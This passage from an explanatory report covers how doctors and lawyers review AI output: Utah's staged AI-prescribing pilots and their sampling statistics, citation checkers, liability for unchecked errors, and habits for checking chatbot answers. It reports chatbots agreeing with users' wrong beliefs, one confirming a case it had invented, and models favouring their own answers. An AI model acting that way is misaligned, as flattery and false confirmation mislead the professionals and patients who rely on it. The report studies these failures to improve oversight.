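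Errors can also pass from one item to the next. If the AI overlooks a patient's kidney disease when it pulls his history, the prevention plan will omit the tests he needs for it. A doctor who compares the plan with the history will find that they agree. She would have to go back to the record, or ask the patient, to discover that both are wrong. Seugling similarly advises checking what a new chart-reading version of OpenEvidence takes from a patient's chart against the chart itself.

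The other danger is that confirming items becomes routine. A doctor with 12 such visits in a day has 60 items to confirm, and nearly all of them will be fine. After a few weeks she may confirm them without reading them. The hospital could require her to enter something for the riskiest items, such as the source she compared the medication list with, and let her simply confirm the rest. If it required an entry for every item, she would soon type the same thing each time.

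### Review that loosens as results come in

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI work without a doctor's approval. A state programme lets companies operate for a year with some licensing rules suspended. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. It offers only topical treatments, and only to adults without severe acne. The system uses face scans and a questionnaire to choose from preapproved treatments.

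Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample. Accounts differ on the number of physicians in the first stage and the sampling in the last. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's post, describes two physicians independently approving each prescription in the first stage. In the last, it describes physician review of a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician at the start and weekly samples at the end.

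To move to the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The arrangement assumes that a good early record predicts a good later one. How much it predicts depends on the number of cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

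so even a perfect run of 100 remains compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. Nolla doesn't need a perfect run, because five disagreements in 100 would still satisfy the agreement target. Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter targets. It needs more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The worst results that would pass compare like this:

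| Result | Cases | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 | 3.0% |
| No errors | 500 | 0.6% |
| 5 disagreements (Nolla's limit) | 100 | 10.2% |
| 4 disagreements (Legion's limit in its first stage) | 250 | 3.6% |
| 9 disagreements (Legion's limit in its second stage) | 1,000 | 1.6% |

Two dermatologists can reasonably choose different acne creams, and the wrong one usually causes a rash or nothing at all, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean harm. A 3% error rate might be tolerable for mild acne but would be alarming for blood thinners. So acne is a sensible place to start, but success with it wouldn't justify the same 100 cases for a more dangerous drug.

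Agreement is also weaker evidence if the physician sees the AI's choice before forming her own. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, but that figure could include prescriptions they just didn't object to. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so at least one reviewer has an interest in the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows for outside auditors vetted by the state, which would help if they see enough cases. A better test would have independent physicians prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's answer, then compare their prescriptions with the AI's.

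The last stage is the most likely to miss a decline. With 300 prescriptions a month and a 10% sample, a physician reads 30. If an update pushed the error rate to 5%, she would still have about a 21% chance of finding nothing wrong that month:

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

By the end of the third month, the chance of finding no errors in any sample would be about 1%, but the AI would already have issued 900 prescriptions, about 45 of them wrong.

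Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, was more controversial. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. It wrote that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who don't get one may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". It wanted the state to shut the pilot down, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that practising specialists vet such pilots and that the state monitors them strictly.

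The board's concern is reasonable, and agreement rates don't resolve it. A reviewer who asks only whether a renewal was acceptable may approve the same prescription 20 times in a row without asking whether the patient should still be taking the drug. But a rushed doctor can renew a prescription just as mechanically, so the state should compare the pilot's patients with similar patients whose doctors handle the refills. The state does seem to have learned from the dispute about consultation, since Nolla worked with the medical board before its launch.

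### Software that checks citations

A firm can also run every draft through a citation checker before filing it. The two types of checker do different things.

A *lookup* program searches a legal database for each case and compares each quotation with the text of the judgment. It can catch an invented case, a wrong volume number and a quotation that appears nowhere in the source. Many databases also mark judgments that a later court has overruled. A lookup would probably have caught the invented citations in *Mata*, and comparing the texts would have exposed the false quotations in *Farris*. A lookup can also wrongly flag genuine decisions that its database doesn't hold.

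Lookup programs can't check whether a case supports the argument, so they would have passed the real precedents that the briefs in *Farris* misreported. To catch misreported cases, a firm needs a checker that uses a language model to compare the judgment with the claim. Such checkers miss errors and raise false alarms, as the tests on excerpts from legal briefs showed.

Even an imperfect checker can direct a lawyer's attention. Take a brief with 40 citations, of which one is misreported. A checker that catches 85% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones will flag about five:

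$$0.85 + 39 \times 0.10 \approx 4.8$$

A lawyer who reads only the five authorities the checker flagged will finish quickly, but has a 15% chance of never reading the bad one. If she reads all 40 and spends extra time on those five, the checker saves her no time but makes the brief safer. She has to read all 40 if the court requires lawyers to verify every authority. For an internal note, a firm might prefer that she read only the five.

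Neither sort of checker will find a precedent that the draft leaves out, because there is no citation to examine. Checking citations also won't reveal that the draft overlooks a fact about the client, such as that the client was a child at the time of the accident. Someone has to search for missing authorities and compare the argument with the client's file.

Unlike a written policy, software can enforce a check. Sullivan & Cromwell's rules depended on busy people remembering to follow them during an emergency. A firm can set up its filing system to block a brief until a citation lookup has run and a named lawyer has dealt with each citation it flags. The lookup should use a database separate from the tool that wrote the draft, since that tool may have invented the citation.

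### Who should carry the blame

All these arrangements put a person's name on the result. Critics object that a reviewer without the time or means to check adds no safety and only takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. In her account, the nearest human operator is held responsible for a failure he had little power to prevent, while the technology and its makers keep their reputation.

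Whether a reviewer can properly check every draft often depends on how much time she is given. If a hospital sends a doctor 60 drafts a day, a proper check takes 90 seconds and her schedule allows 30 minutes, she can check 20 of them. The hospital has in effect decided that the other 40 will go out unchecked. She can choose which 40, but it's hard to see why she alone should answer for an error in one of them.

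Some people therefore propose that whoever could reasonably have prevented an error should be liable for it. The developer would answer for an update that made the model worse, the hospital for an impossible workload, and the doctor for an error she had the time and knowledge to catch. Each would then have a reason to fix what only they can fix, whereas fining the doctor gives the developer no reason to test its updates.

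Utah's pilots partly do this. In its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Nolla accepts full responsibility for operating and monitoring its system, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. Legion's agreement also leaves patients free to sue if they are harmed. Holding the company liable makes sense when no doctor sees a prescription beforehand, because only the company could have prevented the error. Liability protects patients less if the company goes bankrupt, although Nolla's contract requires it to have the financial resources to run the system responsibly.

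The proposal is harder to apply where control is shared. A wrong dose might result from a confusing draft, a rushed doctor and a hospital that switched off a warning, and a patient could spend years in court while those responsible blame one another. One answer is to let the patient claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the bill. The question is becoming more pressing in the United States, where the government published a roadmap for safe clinical AI in November 2026 and is preparing to have insurance pay for it. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap*, expect these payments to raise difficult questions about who is liable for mistakes.

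Another risk is that professionals will arrange to have no control over a draft. If lawyers could escape liability by showing that a brief arrived five minutes before the deadline, they would start arranging for briefs to arrive that late. The Delaware judge's approach deals with this reasonably well. The local counsel still broke the rules, because he could have refused to file, but the lawyers who had more opportunity to find the errors paid the fines.

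Courts probably can't always assign liability to whoever controls the software. A judge has authority over the lawyers who appear before her, but usually not over the company that wrote their software. She also needs someone she can hold to a promise that the cited cases are real. Lawyers will therefore have to keep answering to the court for their tools, even if they can later recover the cost from the vendor.

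### What an acceptable arrangement needs

A named person must be responsible for each kind of error. "The partner reviews the draft" doesn't specify whether she looks up the cases, reads them, or searches for missing ones. Searching for missing cases is the task most likely to go unassigned. It needs someone who knows the field and either searches without the chatbot or writes down what the answer should contain before reading the draft.

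The reviewer needs enough time, and the employer should work out how much before it introduces the tool. If a proper check of the day's drafts takes 90 minutes and nobody has that long, the clinic should produce fewer drafts or limit them to messages where an error would do little harm. The reviewer also needs the right to refuse. Local counsel who receives a brief an hour before the deadline should be able to ask the court for another day without losing the client.

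When two people check a draft, each needs a separate task and access to the original sources. A reviewer who reads only a colleague's summary of a judgment, or only the AI's summary of a patient's history, will repeat any mistake in it.

The employer should also test whether the checks work. It can use Biro and colleagues' method and occasionally plant an error in a draft, with a safeguard that stops the draft from going out. Catching nine of the first ten errors would be encouraging, though ten is too few to prove much. If reviewers catch only three, the employer has discovered the problem without harming a client. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, and managers should use the results to change workloads and training before they consider punishing anyone. Otherwise reviewers will put their effort into spotting the tests.

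A hospital or regulator that wants to reduce checking should decide what error rate it could accept, then review enough cases to rule out a higher one. For an accepted rate of 1%, that means about 300 cases without an error. The hospital or regulator should return to full review after a change of model, a serious error or a move to a new group of patients. The organisation that decides to reduce checking should be liable for the errors that get through as a result, since the doctor who used to sign the prescription no longer sees it.

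## How to judge whether an answer is accurate and fits the case

A reviewer with plenty of time and all the original sources can still approve a wrong answer if she doesn't know how to check it. Good checking starts before she asks the chatbot anything, because the wording of her question affects the answer, and reading the answer affects her own opinion.

### Before asking

A lawyer or doctor should first decide whether she could recognise a wrong answer. She can test this by writing down two or three things a good answer would have to mention. A family doctor asking about high blood pressure in pregnancy might write "which drugs could harm the baby, when to send the patient to hospital". If she can't write anything, she probably won't notice an omission. She can still use the answer as a list of things to look up or raise with a colleague.

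Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy that trains lawyers, has a stricter rule. It advises people not to learn anything new from output they are reviewing, because the AI may persuade them of something false. That would rule out many of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence, since those questions fall outside their field. It seems enough to treat anything new as unconfirmed until another source supports it.

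She should also write down her own answer. Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines* that W. Michael Brode recommends this in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and wants developers to design their software to give users a chance to do it. Brode's reason, as Seugling summarises it, is that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out.

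Human and model errors can add up because people and models are prone to some of the same mistakes. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives the example of a patient with epilepsy who collapses. His heart tracing shows complete heart block, which can itself cause a collapse, but a model settles on a seizure because of his history. A tired doctor could easily do the same. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, which describes a study of ten such biases, these biases appear throughout the medical literature used to train the models.

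An error in a doctor's question can also carry over into the chatbot's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour, in December 2024 and January 2025. One group gave the case to a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its opinion before answering. The other group answered first, then gave the chatbot the case and their answers, which they could then revise. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own.

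Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that chance could easily explain. They scored 75% unaided, but that figure came from the second group's first answers, so some of that group's later gain may come from looking at the case a second time. The AI-first group did 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

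Everett's trial is only weak evidence against writing down a view first, because it mostly tested cases where the AI was right. The AI scored 87% by itself and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so physicians who deferred to it usually gained. Columbia University reported that physicians defer more when they see the AI's answer first, which helps when the answer is right and harms when it is wrong.

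The physicians who went first also showed the AI their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% when it hadn't. This happened even though it was told to analyze the cases independently. A doctor could avoid the problem by writing her view on paper and leaving it out of the chat, but the trial didn't test this.

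Bihorac also cites the study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an increasingly unreliable AI. Recording their own judgment first didn't improve their overall accuracy, so the evidence that this habit prevents errors is weak. But the habit takes only a minute and lets the doctor see where she and the chatbot disagree, which is a sensible place to start checking.

Students may need help forming their own view of a case before they see a chatbot's answer. Bihorac describes a Chinese preprint in which fourth-year medical students practised with an AI that gave answers on request, with one that only asked them to explain their reasoning, or with none. A week later, they each diagnosed one difficult case without AI. Of those who started with the questioning AI and got no answers from it, 24.6% were right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and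 9% of those who practised alone. The analysis left out more than a fifth of the students and rests on a single case, so the figures are uncertain. But a student who can't form a view could reasonably ask the chatbot to question her before it suggests an answer.

### Asking without suggesting the answer

It is better to ask a chatbot "What is the time limit for this claim, and what could shorten or extend it?" than to write "Confirm that my client still has time to sue", because the second wording invites agreement. Models are trained partly to give answers that human raters like, and raters tend to like agreement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that models may adjust their confidence to match the user's beliefs.

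Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's notes change a model's answer. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, first without the notes and then with them. The prompt told the models to do their own analysis even when they had the notes. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without reasoning (the step-by-step work a model does before answering), but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's rate hardly changed.

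These figures show how far the errors might add up. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot each miss the right diagnosis in 20% of cases, independently of each other. Both then miss it in 4%. If the doctor's wrong list makes the chatbot miss it more often by the average amount, both miss it in about 5%, and with GPT-4o's figure in about 10%:

$$0.20 \times (0.20 + 0.054) \approx 0.05 \qquad 0.20 \times (0.20 + 0.298) \approx 0.10$$

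Brode's warning was serious for a popular model of 2024 but, on this evidence, matters less for the better models of late 2025. Physicians in Everett's trial did better with AI in either order, so the warning doesn't mean that doctors do worse with a chatbot than without one.

Notes from an expert, by contrast, raised the models' rate of including the right diagnosis by 20.4 points, though partly because the notes contained it and the models could repeat it. Whether a doctor's notes help or hinder the chatbot therefore depends on whether she is right, which she doesn't know.

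A doctor can first ask the question without giving her own view, save the answer, and only then share what she thinks. If she has to include her view from the start, she can add that she is unsure. In simulations with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, Lopez and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty recovered the accuracy lost to wrong notes and kept the benefit of good ones. Because these were simulations, it isn't clear how much this would improve doctors' final decisions.

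A patient's own theory can bias a chatbot's answer, just as a doctor's can. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that models tended to adopt simulated patients' misconceptions when the patients described their problem in a biased way, and that weaker models did much worse. Similarly, a lawyer who pastes in a client's angry email may get an answer that accepts the client's version of events. She should separate the facts the client can prove from what he believes about them.

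### While reading

A long, confident explanation makes an answer seem more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The questions covered trivia and exam subjects, and most participants were not experts in them. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see, from the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

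Participants overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers then had the models write explanations in three lengths, with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

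The models are old and the participants weren't professionals, but the mistake is natural because a colleague who gives four reasons has usually thought harder than one who gives none. A chatbot can produce four reasons for a wrong answer just as easily. Contract law professors also tended to prefer longer answers. One defence is to read the conclusion and list the facts it depends on before reading the chatbot's arguments, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

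A chatbot will also state its confidence if asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that, in models tuned to follow instructions, such statements are sometimes better calibrated than the underlying probabilities. But without published calibration figures, a lawyer who reads "I'm 90% sure" would have to record for herself how often such answers are right. If 40 of 50 were right, the true rate would probably be between about 69% and 91%, and she would have some reason to discount the 90% claim. She would need a new record for each new model.

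Explanations affect experts and laypeople differently. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested a tool for diagnosing skin disease on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Columbia University, explanations in plain language raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, laypeople gain on average as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time:

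$$\frac{21}{13 + 21} \approx 0.62$$

The physicians' accuracy held steady when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred more to wrong answers. Orson Xu, the lead author, thinks experts compare an explanation with what they know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence. Xu adds in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often the easiest to mislead.

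Physicians were less resistant in other experiments. Planted errors misled many physicians in the trial in Pakistan, and dermatologists gave up most of their right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Perhaps primary care physicians can judge a picture of a rash more easily than a long argument about a rare disease. Seeing the AI's reasons doesn't always expose a mistake. Bihorac cites a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians in which biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore it.

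A doctor reading outside her field should be wary when an explanation suddenly makes everything clear, because if she doesn't know enough to object to it, her agreement is very weak evidence that it is correct.

### Three steps for checking

Ashoo, an emergency physician, divides the checking of an answer into three steps. They work for lawyers as well:

1. Does the source exist, and does it contain the claim?
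2. Has the chatbot interpreted it correctly, including its limits?
3. Does the conclusion follow from the sources, and does it apply to this client or patient?

The first step catches invented sources, the second catches misreported sources, and the third catches misapplied rules. None reliably catches omissions, so the reader should finish by checking for what is missing. She can compare the answer with the list she made beforehand, then search once without the chatbot.

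Errors at the second step are common. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, in which the evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what the models produced. Leon, a Stanford researcher, studied cardiac surgery tasks and found that the most frequent human failure was accepting flawed output on first review. In the second round, about 10% of the ratings on the most important criteria changed from favourable to unfavourable.

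She should take a statement through all three steps if an error in it would change the advice, such as the dose or the decision to sue. She can leave the rest for later.

### A worked example in law

This example, including the law, is invented. A lawyer's client slipped on spilled milk in a supermarket. The lawyer asks a chatbot to confirm that the store has to prove it inspected the floor. The chatbot answers yes and links to a 2014 appeal court judgment. According to the answer, the court decided that a store must prove it inspected its floors, so a customer needn't show how long a spill had been there.

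*Does the source exist and contain the claim?* The lawyer finds the judgment in an official database. The link works, the name, year and court are right, and paragraph 31 contains the words "the store must prove that it inspected its floors". A lawyer in a hurry would stop here.

*Has the chatbot interpreted it correctly?* She reads from paragraph 25 to the end of the section and finds that the chatbot presented the customer's argument as the ruling. Paragraph 31 summarises that argument, and the court rejected it in paragraph 38. The court held that a customer must produce some evidence of how long the spill had been there, although a store's missing inspection records can count as evidence.

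A more careful lawyer might stop here, correct the sentence and cite the case for what it decided about missing records. Her description of the case would then be accurate but still of little use to the client.

*Does the conclusion apply to this client?* The court sits in a neighbouring state, so its decisions don't bind the courts where the client fell. The lawyer searches her own state's judgments and finds that its highest court has refused to treat missing records as enough by themselves. The store's inspection log, which is in the client's file, also shows that an employee checked the aisle ten minutes before the accident. Since the records aren't missing, even the neighbouring state's rule wouldn't help.

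*What is missing?* Before asking the chatbot, the lawyer had written "how do we prove how long the milk was there?" The answer doesn't deal with this, because it wrongly says that the client needn't prove it. The store deletes its camera recordings after 30 days, so she writes that afternoon to ask it to keep them. This may be the most useful thing she does for the client, and checking the citation wouldn't have led her to do it.

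Her question caused part of the trouble because it asked for confirmation and didn't name the state. A neutral question that named the state might have produced a better answer, though she would have had to check that one too.

### A worked example in medicine

In another invented example, an 82-year-old woman has a blood clot in her leg. Her doctor asks a chatbot for the dose of an injected blood thinner. The chatbot gives a dose of 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours and links to a current guideline. She weighs 50 kg, so she would get 50 mg twice a day.

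| Step | What the doctor finds | If she stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist and contain the claim? | The guideline is current and gives exactly this dose | She would prescribe 100 mg a day |
| Has the chatbot interpreted it correctly? | A footnote halves the daily dose if creatinine clearance is below 30 ml a minute | She might glance at the blood test, see a slightly raised creatinine and still prescribe 100 mg |
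| Does the conclusion apply to this patient? | The patient's clearance is about 24 | She would prescribe the correct 50 mg a day |
| What is missing? | The blood test is three months old, and the patient takes ibuprofen | |

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and creatinine clearance estimates how well they do it. The patient's creatinine level is 1.4 mg per decilitre, only a little above the laboratory's normal range. But small, elderly people produce less creatinine, so a nearly normal level can hide poor kidney function. The standard Cockcroft–Gault formula allows for age, weight and sex:

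$$\frac{(140 - 82) \times 50}{72 \times 1.4} \times 0.85 \approx 24$$

Someone checking in haste would stop at the guideline, and the patient would get twice the correct dose. The drug would build up in her blood and could cause serious bleeding.

The last row matters too, because the patient's kidneys may have got worse since they were last tested. The doctor orders a new test. Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys and also makes bleeding more likely, so the doctor looks for another painkiller.

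A chatbot can give the standard dose correctly, but that dose may not suit the patient if the doctor hasn't mentioned their age, weight or kidney function. Chatbots also sometimes get the standard dose wrong. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research by Doximity in which general models made many dosing errors. Doximity was promoting its own dose-checking tool, which did better in the same research, so an independent test would be more convincing. Even a tool that never misquotes a guideline needs the patient's details, and someone has to check that they are right.

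Ashoo considers the first step straightforward, the second time-consuming and the third something hardly anyone has time for. That is true of a recommendation that combines several studies, but for this dose the third step takes a minute with a calculator and prevents the harm. Professionals usually know more about their own client or patient than about the literature, so the last step may be the one they are best placed to do.

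### Asking a chatbot to confirm a citation

A chatbot can confirm that a case it invented is real, as ChatGPT did for Steven Schwartz. It may also favour its own earlier output. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from a user.

Checking a citation with a different chatbot can also fail, because a citation in the usual format is enough to prompt a plausible summary. The consultancy Midwest Frontier AI found that Google's AI summaries described nonexistent cases when given only the citation, even when the search results included evidence that the case didn't exist, such as a court order criticising a lawyer for citing it. The problem persisted with Gemini 3, but the consultancy gives no error rate, and the finding may not apply equally to newer models.

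A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a confirmation is worth. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's citations are fake. A second chatbot confirms 95% of the real ones but also 60% of the fakes. The share of confirmed citations that are fake is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 6.6\%$$

The second chatbot's confirmation lowers the risk that the case is fake only from 10% to 6.6%. Suppose the lawyer searches an official database instead. It finds 99% of real cases and, because names are occasionally mixed up, appears to confirm 0.5% of fake ones. If the search appears to confirm the case, the risk falls to less than 0.1%, and searching probably takes no longer than asking the second chatbot.

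A second chatbot's rejection of a citation is more informative than its approval. In the same example, 47% of the citations it rejects are fake, so a rejection is a good reason to check. A second chatbot is therefore better at raising doubts than at settling them. It can also point out omissions, as it did in NOHARM, where review by a different model improved the advice. It is more useful to ask "What would a specialist add to this plan, and what would make it wrong?" than "Is this right?"

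Asking the same chatbot again in a new chat can show whether its answer changes. Everett and colleagues noticed that their system gave different recommendations for the same case. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times with a clinician's notes that contained harmful suggestions. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the suggestions that experts thought could kill the patient. When the researchers counted only suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs, the figure fell to 5.3%.

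Few doctors will ask a chatbot the same question 20 times, but three very different answers would be a clear warning. Three identical answers are much weaker evidence that the answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Choosing the most common answer can also discard a good idea that comes up only once.

### Which habits have been tested

Researchers have tested some of these habits on models, some on people and several not at all:

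| Habit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Listing what a good answer must mention | Judgement only |
| Writing down your own view first | Conflicting results from experiments with doctors, and no test of keeping the view out of the chat |
| Asking neutrally, or admitting uncertainty | Simulations show that it changes the models' answers |
| Discounting length and confident tone | Experiments show that people are misled, but not that knowing this protects them |
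| The three steps | Judgement, with indirect support from the dermatology study |
| Checking existence in a database | No trial needed to show that it exposes invented cases |
| Asking a second model for objections | Some support from tests of models, and from doctors who saw warnings based on other models |

In the dermatology study, physicians usually resisted CORA's wrong answers when no citation seemed to support them, but the researchers didn't test whether teaching people to check that citations support an answer helps.

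People who know these habits don't always use them. Errors misled many of the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20-hour course on AI. Employers might do better to build the habits into the work. For example, a prescribing form could calculate creatinine clearance before it accepts a dose, and a research memo could have a required line for the court and jurisdiction of each case.

A trial of the three steps would be fairly simple. Researchers could give lawyers or doctors the same answers, some of them flawed, and equal time to check them, and ask half the participants to record a finding at each step. The researchers would have to count correct answers rejected as well as errors caught.
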